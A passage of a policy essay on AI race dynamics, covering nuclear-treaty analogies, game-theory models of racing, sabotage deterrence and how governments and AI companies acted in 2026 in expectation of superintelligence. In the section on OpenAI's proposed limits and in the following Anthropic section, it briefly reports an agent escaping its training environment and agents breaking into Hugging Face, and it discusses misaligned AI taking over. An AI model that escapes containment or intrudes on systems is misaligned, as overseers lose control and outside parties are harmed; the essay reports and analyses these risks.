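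The episode offers some encouragement. Less than a year after Hiroshima, the only country with nuclear weapons formally offered to give them up, which shows how quickly a radical idea can become official policy. The plan also left a legacy in nuclear safeguards, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. In 1957 governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could inspect nuclear sites but had much weaker powers than the plan had proposed.

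The nuclear non-proliferation treaty took effect in 1970 and is still in force. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are nine today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced that it was leaving. Along with the treaty, the cost of weapons and American promises of protection kept other countries from building them.

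The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also a clear case of lock-in. It recognises only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so a date diplomats chose in the 1960s still gives five countries a special legal status. Those countries haven't disarmed. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, reports that the treaty's members reached deadlock over Iran in May, after similar failures in 2015 and 2022. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, finds them still divided over disarmament, proliferation and peaceful uses in November. The treaty has stayed in force despite three failed conferences in a row.

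Other nuclear agreements have been less durable. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A's agreement would have to hold for eleven years, from 2029 to 2040. Its chance of lasting that long would be 80% if the risk of collapse were 2% each year, but only 57% if the risk were 5%. A late collapse would be more dangerous than an early one.

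AI may be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear tests are easier to detect, and that extra warheads add little once a country can reliably retaliate, whereas more capable AI may always add to a country's advantage. Developing AI has also become three times easier every year, while enriching uranium has not. But Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that AI is far more dangerous than a nuclear arsenal to the country that owns it, because it might turn on its owners or help a president become a dictator. A leading country that believed this would have a selfish reason to keep an agreement, even if it expected to win the race.

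### Which decisions could last

The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has lasted because weapons need scarce materials, inspectors can look for them, and most members still benefit. A rule for AI would need similar support that kept working during the transition.

| Decision made now | Why it could last | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns and controls chips and factories | The owners start the transition with them | Much faster growth elsewhere, or seizure |
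| What AIs refuse to do | Models may pass refusals on to the successors they help train | Retraining, or mistakes in the original training |
| Verification systems | The equipment and inspectors are already in place | AI that finds flaws in them, or dangerous AI that needs few chips |
| Unenforced promises to share power | Only the winner's goodwill | A clear winner |
| Bans on publishing or exporting methods | They can delay rivals for a time | Independent discovery or theft |
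| Rules that only a weaker government could enforce | Habit and public support | A company or ruler strong enough to ignore them |

Spreading hardware across many owners won't keep power divided if only some of them keep building. Suppose two blocs each have half the world's chips. If one stopped building and the other doubled its stock every year, the first would have only 11% of the total after three years. An agreement to divide power would also have to cover new factories and, eventually, resources in space.

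Of the decisions made now, those about what AIs refuse to do could last longest. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare AI to the constitutions and scriptures that have helped institutions survive for centuries because people could copy them unchanged. A government run by AI could copy its officials and their loyalties in the same way. If today's developers trained models never to help anyone seize power, and each generation of models trained the next to refuse too, the rule could outlive the companies that made it. But anyone who controlled a model's training could remove the refusal, so it would last only if outsiders could check what each new model had learned.

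Verification is the most urgent of these because it takes time to prepare and can't easily begin in the middle of a race. Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring equipment for Plan A to take a year or two to develop, which could be longer than the intelligence explosion it is meant to detect.

Bad decisions could last as long as good ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that two countries could bind themselves to a treaty enforced by AI and be unable to escape it even if both came to regret it. Any agreement strong enough to survive the transition should therefore let its members change it together, but not alone.

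## How belief in a decisive lead can start a race

Whether rivals would sign such an agreement depends partly on what they expect the winner of the race to gain. A government that believes, even wrongly, that the first superintelligence will give its owner control of the world has a reason to hurry now, years before anyone can build one. In 1939, physicists who feared a German atomic bomb urged the American government to support research on one. Late in 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, but the US still tested its own the following July.

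Acting on the belief could also help make it true. Davidson thinks one country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it kept its technology from spreading, and a government is more likely to try this if it already expects the lead to be decisive. But the attempt could backfire, because rivals who shared the belief would spend more, steal more and perhaps attack.

### Trading safety for speed

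A team that badly wants to finish first can save time by skipping precautions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of how much safety teams might give up to win. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model randomly assigns each team a capability between zero and a maximum, *µ*, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.75, its AI has a 75% chance of working and a 25% chance of causing a disaster. When *µ* is large, capability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

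The model represents hostility between teams with a number, *e*, called enmity. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1.5 both start at complete safety, and neither knows how capable either team is. Each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about 0.67 points. The added risk of disaster offsets only half a point of that gain, because it matters only if the team wins. Each team therefore benefits from cutting safety until both reach a level of 0.75. At that level a win is worth only three-quarters as much, so the benefit of another cut has also fallen to half a point. Each team still has a 50% chance of winning, but the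 chance of disaster is now 25%.

With *n* teams, the safety level in this version is *µ*/(*e* × *n*), capped at 1 (complete safety). The table shows the chance of disaster when *µ* = 1.5, both in this version and in those where the teams know more.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
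| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own shortcuts. But if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams make it less likely that a weak, reckless one wins. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

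Information raises the danger for a similar reason. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and stronger teams have to allow for that. When everyone's capability is public, the worst case is a close race. If *e* is 1 and two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2, where its rival could catch up only by dropping every precaution, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Today's leading AI companies publish benchmark scores and are often only months apart, so they are probably closer to this case than to the one where nobody knows any team's capability.

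The teams act on how bad they think a rival's victory would be for them, which they may overestimate. In the first column, two teams that wrongly consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster create a 25% risk of a real one, while two that value it at half their own success create no risk. Nobody can measure *µ* or *e* for actual companies, so the percentages aren't forecasts. In the model, teams also know how dangerous their shortcuts are, and a team that underestimated the danger would take more of them.

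### Whether to join the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team is racing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, models when a country would choose to race. Two countries each choose between a steady pace and a faster, riskier one. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one country races, the other still has a chance *x*, below one half, of coming first. If either races, *c* is subtracted from both countries' payoffs for the added danger of catastrophe.

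A country that races alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The table shows one country's expected payoffs for three illustrative sets of beliefs, with *x* = 0.3.

| What both countries believe | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big advantage, small danger (*A* = 100, *B* = 20, *c* = 10) | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| Big advantage, large danger (*A* = 100, *B* = 20, *c* = 25) | 60 | 51 | 19 | 35 |
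| Smaller advantage, small danger (*A* = 100, *B* = 60, *c* = 10) | 80 | 78 | 62 | 70 |

The beliefs in the top row create a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 50, although both would get 60 if they held back. With either of the other sets of beliefs, each country does better by matching what it expects its rival to do, whether that is racing or holding back.

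Beliefs about when AGI will arrive can also start a race. In a longer version of the model, the countries keep investing until one of them reaches AGI. Suppose the payoffs are those in the top row, but steady development earns a country 1 more per year than racing, perhaps because more of its chips serve customers. A country then does best to hold back if its rival does, as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any year is below one in seven. If both governments had been holding back but came to expect AGI within a year or two, they would start racing, even though the prize and the danger had not changed.

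In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the US and China in a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but each country does best by sabotaging the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which AGI might make possible), repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated play often helps people cooperate because they can punish a cheat in the next round, but there may be no next round if the cheat has won for good. Cooperation on nonproliferation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

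### Striking first

A country that expects to lose the race could also try to stop the winner. Suppose a strike on a rival's data centres carries a 20% chance of a disastrous war and otherwise ends the threat. If a government thinks domination by the rival would be as bad as the war, it will strike when it believes the chance of domination is above 20%, even if the real chance is zero.

Karl Mueller argues that peace depends less on the speed of progress towards AGI than on what leaders believe about it (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). He compares a China that expected a decisive defeat to Japan in 1941, which started a ruinous war out of strategic desperation. The country in the lead might also attack, to keep its monopoly. Attacks could range from missiles and cyberattacks to the assassination of researchers.

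A little evidence suggests that the belief has this kind of effect. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to a newly developed AGI. Those who thought it gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. However, they may have been more hawkish to begin with, and their advice had no real consequences.

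Mueller advises a country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that the US government has less influence over such expectations than AI companies, which have good reasons to raise them when they want investors. James Fearon argues in the same collection that AGI won't end nuclear deterrence. A government that believed this would have less reason to take extreme measures.

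China's leaders may not feel desperate. They might prefer to let American companies do the expensive work and then put the results to better use, and an attack would spoil that plan. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. China's leaders could quickly change their view if one breakthrough convinced them they were about to lose.

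### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think states will threaten each other's AI projects anyway and should make those threats orderly. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which rivals sabotage any state's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence before it succeeds. They might start by secretly spoiling a training run, move on to cyberattacks on data centres, and finally bomb them. The prospect of sabotage should deter states from making the attempt.

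MAIM relies on acting before the rival has its weapon, unlike the mutual assured destruction its name recalls, which relies on retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. They want states to explain in advance which activities would provoke which response, and eventually to inspect one another's data centres.

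The first difficulty is detection. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), notes that chips and data centres are fairly easy to watch but a better algorithm isn't. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. False alarms are also possible, since a large purchase of chips might be for an ordinary cloud service. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is secretly rushing to superintelligence, and spies detect 80% of real attempts but raise a false alarm in 10% of years without one. About 70% of their alarms would be false. Better spying would help, but the same spies could steal the technology, and the rival would have trouble telling whether they had come to monitor its work or to steal it.

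Another difficulty is deciding what would trigger an attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argues that stable deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and that MAIM in its current form doesn't meet the conditions for it. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at a large fleet of AIs that designs its successors with no human involvement. They add that vague lines can work too. The US has never said exactly how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested it. But cutting off a country's electricity is an unmistakable act, whereas companies hand research over to AI task by task, and no single step would obviously justify an attack.

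The most serious problem with threatening to attack a rival's AI projects is the risk of escalation. Mazarr doubts that either the US or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat may not be believable. If it were, each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and might attack because it misread what it saw. Arnold describes how fear of an attack could cause one, since a government that expects to be attacked when its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence has a reason to attack first. The threat may also fail to deter, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged.

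Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself, and that even a state determined to continue would have to divert money into protecting its project, which would slow it down. They are right that fear of sabotage would exist without their plan, but that doesn't show that announcing the threats would make anyone safer. Their comparison with American action against Iran's nuclear programme is also of limited use, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

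### Riding out a rival's advance

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to retaliate. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the US to have a similar ability with AI. They see serious danger in an all-out race, and blame the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their strategy, the US would make its AI industry harder to disable and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared, so that it could avoid disaster whoever reached AGI first. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

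The practical measures probably resemble those in Mueller's earlier chapter, such as spreading computing power over many sites, including in allied countries, and getting better at tracing secret attacks. If they worked, a country could live safely with a rival's AGI. In Abraham and colleagues' model, this would raise *B* and shrink *A* − *B*, so the country would gain less by racing. The rival would also have less reason to race, since its lead wouldn't give it control.

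Mazarr proposes a similar plan, with a formal promise between the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence gathering, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. The plan fits his expectation that superintelligence will arrive unevenly, in many small steps. If an intelligence explosion put one side years ahead within months, defences built for gradual threats might be useless.

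Resilience also conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, because rivals can't stop a project that can survive an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that protecting data centres too heavily could itself look like a drastic escalation. Governments would have to choose between easing their own fear of attack and easing their rivals' fear of an unstoppable project. Protection against foreign missiles also wouldn't help a country that lost control of its own AI.

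### The case for racing

Even so, a government may be right to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing but gives a good example of why a rational government might do it. Suppose the US can build superintelligence now, with a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the US holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build a superintelligence that either escapes control or gives China a decisive military advantage. If American leaders consider all these outcomes equally bad, they should build it, because that carries the smaller risk.

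The answer can change if losing control is worse than Chinese dominance. If a Chinese project would carry the same 10% risk, holding back means a 2% chance of lost control and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance. That is better than a 10% chance of lost control if losing control is more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. The physicist Arthur Compton went much further. Discussing the fear that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

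But the case for racing gets much stronger as China becomes more likely to continue alone. If the chance were 60%, losing control would have to be 13.5 times as bad as Chinese dominance to justify holding back. If China were certain to build superintelligence at the same risk, holding back would never make sense, because the world would still face a 10% risk of losing control and the US would also face a 90% chance of Chinese dominance.

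This reasoning leaves out how racing affects the risk. If hurrying raised the American risk to 25%, while an unopposed China took its time and kept the risk at 10%, holding back would again be better if losing control were more than six times as bad. Supporters of an American lead, such as Aschenbrenner, hope to avoid the problem by getting far enough ahead to slow down and be careful. Katzke and Futerman doubt this would work. They think the US could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, if it could hide the project, or if its rivals thought they might win. Rivals who didn't understand the stakes wouldn't be racing, and a project that needed enormous data centres would be hard to hide. A race that rivals thought they could win would be too close to leave time for caution.

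### When the problem becomes trust

A race becomes a problem of trust when each side would rather hold back, provided that the other does too. In Abraham and colleagues' model, this happens when the danger, *c*, is greater than the gain from racing alone. How much trust a country needs also follows from their payoffs. It should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above

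(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*.

With the larger advantage in the table, the numerator is 16. If *c* is 25, a government must be at least 64% confident in its rival. If *c* is 50, 32% is enough. If *c* is 10, the fraction is greater than 1, so even complete confidence is not enough.

The most important belief here is that the winner may lose control of its AI, because that would make winning dangerous. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects a decisive advantage should already hold this belief, for two reasons. First, a system able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control. Second, a system could get that far ahead of every rival only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to test methods of control, and a race would leave even less. IAPS likewise lists both a decisive advantage and a takeover by misaligned AI as reasons to take the race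 seriously. Someone could still expect a decisive advantage and think control will be easy, but they would need a separate argument for that.

Other beliefs have the same effect. Leaders might fear that racing would start a war, or that the few people controlling a superintelligence could take over their own country. An American president who wanted to protect democracy from China would then also have to worry about an American project.

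To avoid a race, both governments have to see the danger, and each has to know that the other does. If the US puts *c* at 25 and China puts it at 10, China will race regardless, and the US will race in response. The same could happen if both put it at 25 but China wrongly thought the US put it at 10. Speeches about the danger are unlikely to convince the other side, because each government would gain by frightening its rival into slowing down while continuing its own work.

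Inspections would be more convincing, but their effect would depend on what the inspectors disclosed. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Mueller, argues that uncertainty about rivals' progress is the main source of instability, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Armstrong and colleagues find that openness about capabilities usually makes racing teams take more risks. Kreps fears a mistaken attack, while Armstrong and colleagues are concerned with skipped precautions. An inspector who confirmed that both countries were keeping to an agreed pace could reduce both dangers. If there were no agreement and an inspector revealed that the countries were almost level, that might prevent a mistaken attack but would give both a reason to skip more precautions.

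## What governments and laboratories have done in expectation of superintelligence

Models of racing show how the expectation of a decisive lead could change what governments do. It is harder to tell whether it has, because most steps that suit a government expecting superintelligence also suit one that only wants to sell more chips or stay ahead of China. Official language does little to reveal which motive is at work. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, so an American document that uses the term may now be about a chatbot on a government website. Motive is easier to judge from what a government gave up to carry out a decision, and from whether the decision's details would make sense if superintelligence weren't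 coming.

### Racing

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the commission meant systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The expectation of something close to superintelligence plainly shaped the proposal, since ordinary software improvements would not require a program on that scale.

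Ordinary rivalry also shaped the commission's proposal. The commission exists to study competition with China, and it offered little evidence that China was racing towards AGI. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. That argument could also be made about older technologies such as the steam engine.

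The commission could only make recommendations, but the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was policy. It compared AI to the space race, promised to speed up permits for data centres, and encouraged companies to sell American chips and models to allies as a package. It argued that the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) describes the plan as an outline of short- and medium-term steps to preserve American advantages, and finds that comprehensive national strategy was getting little attention.

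This looks like industrial policy aimed at competing with a rival. Davidson thought a country could outgrow the rest of the world only by keeping its technology even from friendly democracies, and a government set on doing that wouldn't help its companies export it. Officials also didn't talk as if something dangerous were close. In February 2026, Kratsios recalled that Vice President Vance had sought to move the conversation about AI from safety to opportunity (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

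The US controls on chip exports predate most of the excitement about AI. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China on 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, citing Chinese weapons programmes and surveillance. Expectations about AI may have done more to keep the controls than to create them. By October 2024 the government had a National Security Memorandum on AI itself, which the national security adviser launched in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024). But in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. His government probably would not have accepted those terms if it had expected such chips to decide who ruled the world.

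### Restraint by governments

In May 2026 Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, including for biological, nuclear and cyber dangers (Salvador, 2026, *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*). When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints each government's sentence about the dialogue. The two are almost identical, except that the White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese government called it the AI Dialogue. A week later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down calls for closer cooperation.

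A channel for incidents takes almost nothing to set up and would be useful after an ordinary cyberattack. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the same visit also sped up work on military crisis communications. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, as *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control. The talks are therefore weak evidence that anyone, at least on the American side, was acting in expectation of superintelligence. Neither country has publicly accepted a limit on its own research.

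Demonstrations of what AI could already do seem to have influenced Washington more than forecasts did. In May, news came that the White House was considering an order on testing powerful models before release. In *White House working group on AI*, a statement from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, Hardin (2026) called Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview the "wakeup call" because it could have done great damage to computer systems. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators, but leaves the companies to regulate themselves. Trump described it as "morally binding", and Basu presents it as Washington's response to a series of safety failures.

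### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Under the two principles described in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before its AI passed each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

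To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how badly a text surprises a model. If *p* is the probability the model gave to each word (strictly, each token) that actually came next, perplexity is

e^(−average of ln *p*).

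A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it one in eight has a perplexity of 8. A lower perplexity means better prediction. An agreement could forbid companies to go below a set perplexity until they had met the safety conditions.

A cap on perplexity alone could miss some dangerous improvements. Companies also use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, which is what perplexity measures.

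Altman and Brockman gave fear of superintelligence as their reason, and wrote that they would rather never build it than surrender human control. A commercial motive would explain the proposal just as well. OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its training environment. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and shared limits would stop rivals from gaining during the next one. So far the proposal places no burden on OpenAI, since it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

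The pause was expensive, which makes it better evidence, though it followed an actual failure. OpenAI's leaders linked such failures to what they expected to come. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki as believing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed "for much longer".

OpenAI's other decisions have been mixed. In June it published *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), a plan that calls for an international body able to slow development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. In September it was still aiming to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In August it set up a small Strategic Futures team, founded on the idea that concentration of power is the most serious long-run risk. Ball (2026), in *Introducing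 Intelligence Age*, gives much the same reason for this concern as Kulveit and colleagues did, that states may soon need neither willing soldiers nor taxes on people's work. The team is hard to explain without an expectation of extremely capable AI, but a few salaries are a small expense for a company of OpenAI's size.

### Anthropic's changing commitments

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train models beyond certain levels of danger without adequate safeguards, even if that meant pausing alone. It dropped the unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping while competitors raced ahead.

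Expecting superintelligence can be a reason for that decision or against it. If superintelligence is near and rivals are less careful, a cautious company that stops may only let them take the lead. But a company with no view about superintelligence would also dislike a promise to stop selling better products, so the decision alone doesn't show which motive was behind it.

In June, Amodei (2026) explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* how his expectations had shaped what Anthropic asked of governments. He thought that if AI kept improving with computing power for another year or two, it would probably amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". But in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and a law written too early might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety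 procedures and report serious incidents. After Mythos Preview showed what AI could do to computer security, he wanted binding rules like those for aircraft, with compulsory tests and audits and a power to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model.

By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two would now be worth far more.

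In November Anthropic acted on this on its own, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Amodei points out that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it.

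The 14-day rule is the more revealing of the two. Suppose a company produces a better model every three months and uses each one to build the next. A two-week wait after each model would slow it by about 13%. If it produced a model every two weeks, the same wait would halve its speed. The rule matters most in an intelligence explosion, so a company that didn't expect one would have little reason to adopt it, except perhaps for show.

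Basu reports that Anthropic had been preparing to sell shares to the public, so it may have been acting for show. Better security for the weights also protects the company's most valuable property from theft. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety, which is a lot to give up for appearances.

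Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a strategy called the "Race to the Top", in which safety and commerce are hard to separate. Anthropic adopts good practices and recruits people who admire them, which puts pressure on competitors to follow. He admits that this works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore also racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same. He thinks the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it is against its own interests.

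### What would settle the question of motive

Future behaviour could separate the explanations better than more statements of purpose:

| Decision | What would point to expected superintelligence | What would point to commerce or ordinary rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project proposal | Congress funds a secret project and keeps its results from American companies | Money goes mainly to existing contractors, for products they already sell |
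| AI Action Plan | Officials begin to restrict exports of the best models even to allies | Officials judge success by sales and market share |
| Chip export controls | Controls tighten as AI does more AI research, whatever happens in trade talks | Controls loosen in return for revenue or concessions |
| US-China talks | Both sides accept inspections or limits on training | The channel handles only hacking, accidents and military crises |
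| OpenAI's limits | OpenAI accepts a strict limit while it is ahead | OpenAI supports limits only when they would hold back a competitor |
| Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitments | Anthropic accepts binding rules once they also cover its rivals | Anthropic opposes such rules when they threaten sales |
| Anthropic's delay | It delays again after its share sale, when few people are watching | The delay turns out to match a shortage of chips |

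Records written before a decision would be better still. Historians can read the declassified estimates that explain why American officers doubted that an early atomic attack would defeat the Soviet Union. Evaluators with employee-like access to an AI company might see such records within weeks, but they could publish what they found only if the company let them.

### Who expects what

Even people at the AI companies have different expectations. In June, Amodei thought powerful AI was probably a year or two away if progress continued. The Decoder quotes a more guarded forecast from Altman and Pachocki's plan of the same month, that by March 2028 AI might be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. Ball describes the Strategic Futures team as standing "in the foothills of the singularity".

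According to Basu, Trump says AI will eclipse the Industrial Revolution, but it could do so without far exceeding human ability. Mazarr and Agachi also expect AI to change the balance of power between countries, though perhaps more slowly than some enthusiasts claim. In interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies were.

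People at the AI companies may be better informed because they see models before the public does, but many of them own shares that would be worth more if the boldest forecasts came true. A government would therefore learn more from outsiders who had seen the same internal models.

### Whether the forecasts serve the companies

Critics of the companies argue that talk of superintelligence is good for business because investors hear that a company losing money today may soon own the most valuable technology in history. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

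Forecasts of superintelligence can also lead to regulation that favours large companies. Suppose compulsory testing costs $20 million for each model. That is 0.04% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year but 20% for one that earns $100 million, so the rule would protect the larger company from competition. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting smaller companies from some requirements. California's transparency law, SB 53, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

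A company might also talk about vast future problems to avoid firm rules now. In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper of policy ideas for the age of superintelligence, and Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that critics called it a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the paper was a real improvement on earlier ones and liked its ideas on auditing and incident reporting. But he also pointed to lobbying by OpenAI executives through Leading the Future, a campaign group that supports industry-friendly policies.

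A related complaint is that warnings of extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the US and Britain read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. Headlines about catastrophic risks increased concern about those risks without reducing concern about immediate harms. Participants in every group worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

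This is good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint. It is weaker evidence about politics, because people can take on a new worry without dropping an old one, but legislatures have limited time and regulators have limited staff. Researchers could test the political version of the complaint by checking whether committees that held more hearings on superintelligence passed fewer laws on present harms.

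The reply to the charge of self-interest is that an interested party can still be right, and that governments don't have time to wait and see whether it is. Amodei writes that AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls a "country of geniuses" in the several years Congress may need to pass a law. He acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators.

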